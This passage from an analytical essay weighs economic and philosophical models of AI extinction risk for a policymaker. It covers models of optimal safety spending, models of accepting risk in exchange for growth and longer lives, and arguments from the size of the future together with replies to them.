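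Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 13%. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so 65% is not the probability that spending at least 1% of GDP is right.

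Those figures come from a draft dated March 2025. The abstract of Jones's published chapter (2025) keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. One per cent of GDP is now more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones again gave an average of slightly more than 8%, with zero in about a third of the runs. A second economic model, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also supports very large spending on safety.

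### When the best budget is zero

The runs with zero spending are important for the minister, because they show how low an estimate can go before the argument fails. It is best to spend nothing when even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys. In Jones's model, this happens when the following product is below 1:

*effectiveness of a year's GDP × years of spending × value of the removable risk*

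In the main case, a year's GDP removes half the removable risk, and spending lasts ten years, so the first two terms multiply to 5. The removable risk is 0.5%, and 0.5% of roughly 120 years of consumption is 0.6. The product is 3, well above 1, so spending is worthwhile. The last term is proportional to the risk, so the product falls to 1 if the total risk over the decade is about 0.33% instead of 1%. Multiplying 0.5 by 10 is an approximation. The exact formula gives 6.9 for the first two terms, which lowers the threshold to about 0.24%.

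The tournament's forecasts run to 2100, so the minister must convert them before comparing them with a ten-year threshold. The simplest way is to assume a constant hazard, meaning the chance of extinction is the same in every year that humanity survives. The AI experts' 3% over the 78 years from 2022 then becomes 0.39% per decade. The public's 2%, from the survey that asked for percentages, becomes 0.26%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes 0.05%.

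In Jones's model, optimal spending is about 5.6% of GDP using the experts' estimate and zero using the superforecasters'. The public's estimate lies between the exact and approximate thresholds for spending anything. These results are only an illustration, since Jones did not design the model around these surveys and the constant hazard is a strong assumption.

The forecasters didn't assume that the risk was constant over time. The AI experts put only 0.02% on extinction by 2030 but 1.1% by 2050, which implies roughly 0.5% per decade between those dates. By these estimates, the risk is far below the threshold in the 2020s and well above it in the 2030s. The superforecasters' answers never imply more than about 0.07% per decade before 2100, so their estimated risk stays below the threshold throughout.

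### Ten years of spending for the price of one

This model has a problem with its units that greatly changes the results. It calculates the reduction in risk from ten years of spending but compares the benefit with the cost of only one year.

In Jones's main case, the model's optimal spending exceeds his own estimate of what eliminating all the removable risk is worth. He calculates that doing so would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, which justifies spending at most 6% of GDP a year for ten years. The model's optimum is 15.8% a year, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total, and it would remove only two-thirds of the removable risk.

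The same result holds in dollars. If spending a year's GDP removes half the removable risk, it cuts the chance of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. At Jones's reduced value of life, about $6.8 million after discounting, that cut is worth about $17,000 per person. This is less than a year's consumption of $56,000 per person, so someone who accepted all of Jones's assumptions should refuse the trade.

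If the model counted spending in all ten years, the risk needed to justify any spending would be ten times as high, at about 2.4% to 3.3% per decade. None of the tournament groups' estimates would reach that threshold, and neither would Jones's own 1%. The median estimate of the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 would exceed it, at 25% before 2100, or about 3.8% per decade, but that estimate includes disempowerment as well as extinction. The averages from the simulations would also fall.

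Jones's opening calculation avoids this problem by dividing the $100,000 by the number of years. The minister can use the same method to calculate the most that safety spending could be worth. The table does this for the United States, with a population of 340 million, and compares the result with the spending that Jones's model implies.

| Group | Median for 2100 | Risk per decade | Optimum in Jones's model, per year | Value of removing the whole risk, per year |
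|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 0.39% | $1.7 trillion | $900 billion |
| Public, asked for percentages | 2% | 0.26% | $310 billion | $600 billion |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.05% | Nothing | $110 billion |

The last column is an upper limit, since no programme is likely to remove the whole risk. On the experts' estimate, the model's optimal spending is nearly twice that limit, which can't be right. On the superforecasters' estimate, the model's optimal spending is zero, but a programme that worked well enough could still be worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Whether to spend anything depends on how much the money would reduce the risk, and Jones's main case makes pessimistic assumptions about that.

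### Leaving future generations out

Another common argument for spending money to prevent extinction comes from longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future. They point out that extinction would prevent an enormous number of people from ever living. If that counts as an overwhelming loss, almost any reduction in the risk is worth almost any price.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that a democratic government can't base its policy on the overwhelming importance of future generations. Many citizens don't think future generations matter that much, and the policies this view implies would require too much sacrifice from those who do. A government that acted on it would pay researchers to stay away from technologies with even a very small risk of catastrophe, and build underground colonies whose residents never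 left. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions and medical care, and would soon lose the support of most voters.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think the government doesn't need the longtermist argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least five billion people. For the risk over the next century, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 5% for nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI. Combined, these give a 17% risk, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

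Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume these would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that killed five billion of nine billion people would kill five-ninths of Americans if they died at the same rate as everyone else. The measures would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit falls to $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years, which is still more than the cost. Americans already alive would receive about $517 billion of it.

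They chose most of these inputs to make the programme look worse. Their best guess is that it would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

As with the bicycle lock, the overall level of risk matters here only because it affects whether the assumed cut is believable. Cutting a 1.85% risk by 0.1 percentage points means removing about a twentieth of it, which sounds achievable. If the true risk were a tenth as high, the same measures would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same cut.

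AI is also a small part of the programme. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes on preventing pandemics. They can defend the pandemic measures without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. If the measures cut the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8%, they would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Nobody can make the same argument for AI, which has no record of such disasters, so the strongest evidence for the programme as a whole gives little support to its AI spending.

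Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based only on the interests of living people would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist policy, because the most effective measures pass a standard cost-benefit test and further measures reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the overall risk is 1%. Halving either chance cuts the overall risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point. Shulman and Thornley would also let citizens pay extra to protect future generations. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could start again.

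The political argument is persuasive for a programme costing $40 billion a year but weaker for the sums in the table. If the experts are right and safety spending works well, ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify spending several hundred billion dollars a year, and voters might reject that as firmly as they would reject underground colonies.

### How much risk a dollar removes

The most serious weakness of the cost-benefit approach is that nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the first 1% of a year's GDP would remove about 0.35% of the total risk. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about 1.3% of a year's GDP, but they assume it would remove about 5% of the risk, making it about 12 times as effective per dollar. The comparison is rough because their programme also covers pandemics and nuclear war. Neither estimate of risk reduction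 comes from an experiment or a record of past results.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, observes that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, whereas it is less clear what investment in AI safety would consist of. Most of the proposals he looked at would also affect AI development. For example, a rule that delays a new system until it passes a safety test may cost the government very little, but it also delays any benefits the system would have brought. Jones's model doesn't account for this delay, since it assumes that people can buy safety with money without changing how AI develops.

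The minister can still calculate how much the spending would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. At Jones's reduced value of life, spending $310 billion once would have to cut the risk over the next decade by about 0.013 percentage points. That is about 3% of the experts' estimate for a decade and more than a quarter of the superforecasters'. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that the spending would reduce the risk by either proportion.

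Smaller budgets are easier to defend. Even on the superforecasters' estimate, an extra $1 billion would need to remove less than a thousandth of the risk to be worth spending. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. If that is even roughly right, the cheapest and most useful projects may still lack money. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies their method to the 2022 tournament and similarly finds that even quite low forecasts imply high spending, provided that sufficiently cost-effective measures exist. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't name the right figure, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

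This reply is a good argument for spending the first few billion dollars. It doesn't justify the minister spending 8% of GDP, or even 1%, without evidence that the later billions would also reduce the risk. Nobody could directly check whether a project had removed a thousandth of the risk when the size of that risk is itself a matter of opinion.

### Stretching the value of a statistical life

US agencies derive the $10 million figure mainly from the extra pay that workers receive for risky jobs. Studies often examine changes of about 1 in 10,000 in the chance of dying. The experts' estimate for a decade is 39 in 10,000. A standard analysis assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk would pay $39,000 to avoid the larger one.

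The amount people will pay to avoid a risk can't keep rising in proportion to the risk, since very few people could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. At a risk of 0.39%, assuming proportionality is less clearly wrong, because people could spread the payment over many years. Jones accounts for the limits on what people can afford by making each dollar more valuable as consumption falls. But he still starts from a value of $10 million per life, and when he lowers it to $5 million, optimal spending in his model drops from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3%.

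Other official ways of valuing health give lower figures. Health economists often measure a treatment's cost per extra year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 per year of healthy life, their 0.1-point cut would be worth $412 billion, barely more than the programme costs. At the widely cited threshold of $50,000, it would be worth half as much, which is less than the programme costs. They reply that the $50,000 threshold is an old convention with no particular justification, and that many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost at that threshold.

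Another objection, which Lashkari and Chevalier (2025) both raise in *Existential AI risk*, is that extinction may not be equivalent to eight billion separate deaths. Many people would say extinction is worse, because it also prevents everything humanity might have gone on to do. Chevalier notes that some philosophers doubt extinction is bad at all. Adding up the deaths is a compromise, but a useful one for a government, because citizens who disagree about the value of future generations can still agree that they don't want to die.

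Chevalier's objection about who benefits is harder to answer. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first. But if American safety research prevents extinction, it saves everyone, whether or not their governments helped to pay. The calculations for the United States count only American lives, so the spending could be worthwhile for Americans even if nobody else contributed. Other countries, though, would have a reason to wait for the Americans to pay. They might also respond to American limits on AI by developing it faster, which would cancel some of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley see the shared benefit as an opportunity, since a programme that is too expensive for one country can be worthwhile for several that share the cost.

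### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Chevalier tests the method on asteroid impacts, a danger that governments already pay to reduce. A large asteroid could also kill everyone, and deflecting one would protect people in every country. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

Chevalier estimates that without such efforts, the chance of an asteroid destroying all or a large part of the United States is about 2.4 in a million each year. She guesses that the American programme has halved this risk, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. Over ten years, the reduction would save about 4,000 American lives on average, at roughly $750,000 each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, ten times as much. European governments spend about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

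The public doesn't seem to object to the programme. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought the agency shouldn't do it. She suggests that people may care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies, or may find it hard to judge whether spending on such a rare event is adequate. Spending on AI risk would be even harder to judge, because it has no equivalent to astronomers' counts of asteroids.

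The comparison has a weakness, which Chevalier partly acknowledges. Paying $0.75 million for each life saved doesn't show that a government values a life at $0.75 million, any more than buying a $5 smoke alarm shows that someone values her house at $5. The government may have been willing to pay more. Chevalier's inference works only if the next few billion dollars would have saved lives at the same cost, because then the decision not to spend them would show that the government wasn't willing to pay more than that per life. She assumes this for the sake of the calculation, and says that the implied value would be higher if later spending achieved less.

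Even if governments spend less on asteroid protection than cost-benefit analysis recommends, they could be making a mistake. The analysis is meant to show what they should spend, so it would be of little use if it always matched what they already spend. Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI. Her evidence gives more reason to doubt that governments will follow the calculation once they have seen it than to doubt the calculation itself.

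Lashkari's comparison with climate change is more encouraging. He cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of its GDP on limiting climate change, about the same as the 1% that Jones treats as a minimum for AI. But climate scientists can draw on measured trends and damage that has already happened, whereas the minister would be asking taxpayers for a similar amount based on a survey.

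## The case for accepting a high risk for large benefits

The spending models above assume that someone will build advanced AI. A government could instead try to stop it, but would then have to weigh the benefits people would lose. An AI powerful enough to kill everyone might also be powerful enough to cure cancer, and patients would keep dying during any delay. On this view, the finance minister could accept the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk, or even the safety leaders' 25%, and still be right to let development continue.

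In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Later models, which quantify the benefits, sometimes justify far larger gambles.

### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a fixed chance of killing everyone in each year it is used. A planner chooses how many years to run it. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if people survive, they live at the new level of consumption forever.

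Running the AI for one more year puts everyone's future at risk, and in return it makes the survivors 10% richer for good. Population size and the discount rate affect both sides equally, so they cancel out. The planner should continue for as long as this holds:

*annual risk × value of a year of life < growth rate*

She should therefore stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals growth divided by risk. Jones puts that value at about $250,000 for an American who consumes $40,000 a year, or roughly six years of consumption. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss from the first year of use is equivalent to 6% of consumption (1% × 6) and the gain is 10%, so she should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and she should never switch it on. Her decision changes at a risk of about 1.7% a year (10% ÷ 6).

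Even at 1%, she shouldn't run the AI forever. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. She should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

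With logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, whether it takes someone from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. If death scores 0 and an average American life today scores 6, then under Jones's assumptions the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. With a curvature of 3, the ceiling is 6.5.

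The table gives the planner's best choices, using the figures in the working-paper version, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*.

| Curvature of utility | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | Years of use at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, a planner who accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction would never start if she estimated the annual risk to be twice as high. But two planners who agree that the risk is 1% a year can also differ eightfold in the total risk they accept if one uses a utility curvature of 1 and the other a curvature of 2. They disagree about how much good extra money does, so more research on AI wouldn't resolve their disagreement. A minister who focuses on whether to trust the experts or the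 superforecasters could therefore miss that her economists' choice of utility function has already determined the decision.

Jones says he made up the 1% and the 2% to illustrate the model. Most survey estimates are much lower when spread evenly over the years to 2100. The experts' 3% becomes about 0.04% a year, and the safety leaders' 25% becomes about 0.4%. Both are below 1.7%, so in this model both groups should switch the AI on, even though one estimate is about ten times the other. These averages probably understate the risk, though, because they include futures in which nobody builds an AI like the one in the model.

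Logarithmic utility can also lead the planner to accept a higher total risk of extinction when the AI is safer. If the annual risk fell from 1% to 0.1%, she would run the AI for 940 years instead of 40, and the total risk would rise from 33% to about 61%. Few people would make that choice, which is a good reason for the minister to give more weight to the lower rows of the table.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept an annual risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice as much would accept at most about 0.8%. Jones therefore expects poor people to be more willing to gamble. Ministers in a rich and a poor country could agree on the risk and still want opposite policies, even though extinction would kill the citizens of both.

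### When AI also lowers mortality

The first model overstates the benefit of AI because it assumes that growth stops when the planner switches the AI off. If the economy would grow by 2% a year anyway, AI adds only eight percentage points. The total risk the planner accepts then falls from 33% to at most 18% with logarithmic utility, and from 4% to at most about 2.5% with a curvature of 2.

Jones's second model includes the ordinary 2% growth. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year or, in an extreme version, becomes infinite immediately. AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting in each case.

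| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2, Jones's planner would turn down even infinite wealth if the extinction risk were above 7.1%, because adopting AI would only raise the wellbeing score from 6 to 7. If living standards would otherwise stay where they are, that gain would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would also carry people towards 7, and with Jones's discount rate it provides half of the possible gain, which halves the acceptable risk. With exactly logarithmic utility, wellbeing has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth.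 Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with curvatures above 1.

Longer lives justify much more risk than higher consumption does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. With a curvature of 2 or 3, halving mortality would justify an extinction risk of about 25% even if AI added nothing to growth. Part of this gain comes from a larger population, since Jones holds the birth rate constant while people live longer, and his planner counts everyone's wellbeing.

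The surveys are easier to compare with this model because both deal with a single overall risk. The experts' 3% is acceptable with a curvature of 2 and 10% growth, but not with a curvature of 3. The superforecasters' 0.38% is acceptable in every case. The safety leaders' 25%, which includes disempowerment, is far too high with a curvature of 2 or 3 if AI only makes people richer, but just low enough if it also halves mortality. Someone who accepts the leaders' estimate could therefore favour going ahead if they expect AI to reduce mortality that much, while someone who accepts the experts' lower estimate could favour stopping if they expect only higher incomes.

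Jones lists several limits of his model. Its planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. The planner also can't spend money on safety or wait until the risk is lower.

### The comparison with surgery

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped make existential risk an academic subject, goes much further than Jones in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI companies often use, because a healthy person can decline to play Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and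 he argues that superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing.

His first calculation counts only years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence increases life expectancy if:

*(1 − extinction risk) × 1,400 > 40*

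The launch is therefore worthwhile at any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

The argument is stronger for low risks than for the 97%. A 3% chance of immediate extinction reduces each person's expected remaining life by 1.2 years (3% of 40). By this measure, superintelligence would only have to lengthen the average remaining life by about 15 months to make up for the experts' estimate. The gain would need to be eight weeks for the superforecasters' 0.38% and about 13 years for the safety leaders' 25%. Someone who expects AI to bring large medical advances can therefore accept the risks that most surveys report without believing in 1,400-year lives.

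The higher limits depend on treating a year of life in the distant future as worth as much as next year. Bostrom points out that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that could double their remaining years. When he discounts future years at 3%, the centuries at the end of a very long life add almost no value, and the limit falls from 97% to about 44%. With the same discount rate and only 20 extra years of life, the limit is about 15%.

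### Choosing a date

Delaying the launch of superintelligence could make it safer, just as a patient can postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research cuts the extinction risk by a fixed proportion each year, while about 2.5% of people die annually of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile only while the fall in risk outweighs those deaths. The table shows some of the optimal launch dates from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with future years discounted at 3%.

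| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | Never |
| 1% | At once | At once | After 29 years |
| 10% | At once | After 2.6 years | After 11 years |
| 50% | After 7.5 months | After 2.6 years | After 4 years |

For any starting risk of 5% or less, the best delay is under a year, however fast safety research reduces the risk. Superforecasters, at 0.38%, and AI researchers, at 5%, should therefore choose almost the same date, although their estimates differ more than tenfold. At a starting risk of 50%, the best delay depends on the speed of research and is longest when progress is slow. Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and if research hardly reduces the risk at all, waiting achieves little at a moderate starting risk.

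Two further adjustments partly cancel out. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, people should launch sooner. If extra years matter less to someone who already expects a long life, they should wait longer. With both adjustments, the best delay is 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a version of his model in which safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, they already have the system, and research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. They should wait 3.6 months before releasing the system if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

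If the finished system is still some years away, building it sooner can be best, so that this fast safety research can begin. Bostrom summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause briefly before using it widely.

Bostrom makes a stronger case for pausing late than for pausing briefly, because the lengths of these pauses depend heavily on his assumptions about research. Each pause ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. He sensibly expects an early burst of progress, since researchers can test a real system and use it to help with their work. But he has no measurements of how fast the risk would fall or how long the burst would last. If the burst lasted five years, the best pause could be much longer.

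He also warns that a badly designed pause could increase the danger. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, or governments might exempt military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance more suddenly when it ended. He would prefer the leading company to pause by using up some of its lead over its rivals, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when they catch up. He admits that such leads last only a few months, which is too short for even the 1.3-year pause.

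### Whose interests count

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom considers only people alive today. Häggström says he cares about future generations and that the analysis leaves no room for that concern. A critic in the forum discussion of the paper argued that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a faint hope of immortality. The critic also asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Most would call it a catastrophe, but a calculation that counts only the wellbeing of living people would show no loss.

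In his forum replies, Bostrom concedes part of this. He does not claim that counting only living people is the correct view, and says he would not endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a better view and is therefore worth working out separately. He adds that governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and spend far more on current citizens than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change. This shows that governments care less about future people than about present ones, but not that they don't care at all. His model gives future people no weight, and adding even a modest weight could lower the acceptable risk considerably.

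Living people also want things other than a long life for themselves. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. This is his guess, not a survey result, but it is a fair challenge to a model whose limits run from 33% to 97%. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers. His argument doesn't address people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know is dead.

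The comparison with surgery also raises the problem of consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be making the decision for eight billion people. Häggström thinks the company should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and calls Bostrom's silence on the subject shockingly elitist. When a forum critic made a similar point about the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who makes it.

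That reply reasonably defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't give the minister authority to act on the result. Consent wouldn't remove the conflict either. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a majority of healthy people who voted to wait would impose a risk of death on them.

Bostrom says the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose, then, that a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each. Average remaining life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the current 40, so launching would be the better choice under the simple model, though almost nobody would approve of it. Average life expectancy can be useful to a patient choosing for herself, but it is a poor guide for a government that has to justify its decision to the people who would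 die.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of protecting himself with a disclaimer. Bostrom writes that he is adopting the perspective of existing people and leaving future generations for later work, which Häggström says would let him disown the conclusion as merely what that perspective implies. A forum critic made a similar complaint about Bostrom's caveat that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy, and predicted that people would still quote the paper as a general argument for speed. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. His working paper says it is "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise individual life expectancy, while the forum version says "plausible".

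### What a slower path would bring

The medical benefits are the weakest part of the case, because neither model shows that superintelligence would deliver them or that it is needed to achieve them. Bostrom assumes that mortality falls as soon as the launch succeeds. Yet he doubts that slightly weaker AI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of patients. Some of those delays could also slow treatments that a superintelligence invents.

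Uncertainty about the benefits weakens the argument less than one might expect. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of producing 1,400-year lives and otherwise changed nothing, the average remaining life would be 176 years, and Bostrom's simple limit would still be 77%.

A more serious objection is that a slower path might bring the same benefits. Several forum readers complained that the paper treats superintelligence and ordinary death as the only options, when weaker AI and ordinary research might also lengthen lives. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify waiting much longer for superintelligence, perhaps 50 years if people were confident that the treatment would arrive within five. But he expects such a breakthrough mainly if superintelligence is still decades away, and he doesn't estimate how likely the breakthrough is.

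If slower research would raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 100, Bostrom's limit on acceptable risk with a 3% discount rate falls from 44% to 23%. In Jones's second model, if medicine would halve mortality just as soon without the dangerous AI, the AI's only advantage is faster growth. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 29% to about 4% with a curvature of 2, and from 26.5% to about 1.6% with a curvature of 3. The experts' 3% lies between 1.6% and 4%, so the minister would again have to decide how much good extra money does.

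## The case that even a tiny probability is enough

Bostrom's case for building superintelligence soon counts only people alive today. Counting everyone who might ever live equally changes the result completely, because future people could vastly outnumber the living. On this view, even the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, the lowest typical answer in the surveys, would justify strong action, so the finance minister would not need to decide whose estimate is right.

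### The size of the future

Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time (a 1 followed by 23 zeros), which he considers a cautious figure. He also estimates that the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives per century if computers could run simulated human minds.

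Suppose that 10²³ people would live for a century each if humanity survived, and that a policy cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. The policy adds 10¹⁷ lives on average (10²³ × 0.000001), about 12 million times the number of people alive today. Even a far weaker policy would look worthwhile. If the risk is only 1 in 30 million and the policy removes a millionth of it, the average gain is still about three billion lives. A higher estimate of the risk would make the gain larger but wouldn't change the decision, because the gain would already justify more than any government could spend.

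The same reasoning favours accepting long delays to reduce risk. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1% of a billion years is 10 million. In his 2026 paper, the best delays are mostly a few months or years. He anticipated this difference in 2003, when he wrote that someone who cares mainly about existing people must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first.

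The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living and that a life matters equally whenever it is lived. Governments usually discount future benefits. At 3% a year, a life saved 1,000 years from now counts for about one seven-trillionth of a life saved today, so the argument no longer yields astronomical numbers. Many philosophers think it is wrong to discount people's wellbeing merely because they live later. But a minister who agreed with them would still face Shulman and Thornley's objection that a democratic government can't impose this view on citizens who reject it.

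### Why the risk estimate cancels out

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the moral assumptions for the sake of argument but still doubts the conclusion. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) starts from a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*.

If humanity survives this century, it gains this century's value, plus the next century's value multiplied by the chance of surviving that one too, and so on. The total is *v ÷ r*. At a risk of 20% per century, surviving is worth five centuries. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f × r*, so its value is:

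*(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v*

The risk cancels out because when it is higher, the policy adds more to the chance of survival, but the future it protects is shorter. If *r* is 20%, a policy that removes a tenth of this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, a gain of a tenth of a century. If *r* is 0.2%, the same policy adds only 0.02 points, but the future is worth 500 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century.

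The *r* in the model covers extinction from every cause, so the value of reducing AI risk depends on AI's share of the total. In the public's median answers, that share was two-fifths when pollsters asked for percentages and half when they asked for odds. If the risk stays constant, a programme that cuts AI risk by a tenth is worth 4% of a century using the percentages and 5% using the odds, even though the two estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of 600,000.

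In this model, the disagreement between surveys hardly matters, but the stakes are no longer astronomical. If the risk is 20% and 10 billion people live in each century, the gain from Bostrom's one-in-a-million cut falls from 10¹⁷ lives to 50,000 (0.000001 × 5 × 10 billion). At $10 million each, those lives would be worth $500 billion, so the policy might pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it wouldn't outweigh everything else a government does.

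An obvious reply is that future centuries could be much more valuable than this one. Thorstad considers a case where value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as the present one. This growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 times as much if it is 0.2%.

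Bostrom's 10²³ people would also take a long time to appear. The centre of the Virgo Supercluster is more than 50 million light years away, so settlers could not reach it for at least 500,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction stayed at only 0.1% per century, humanity's chance of lasting that long would be less than one in 10²⁰⁰.

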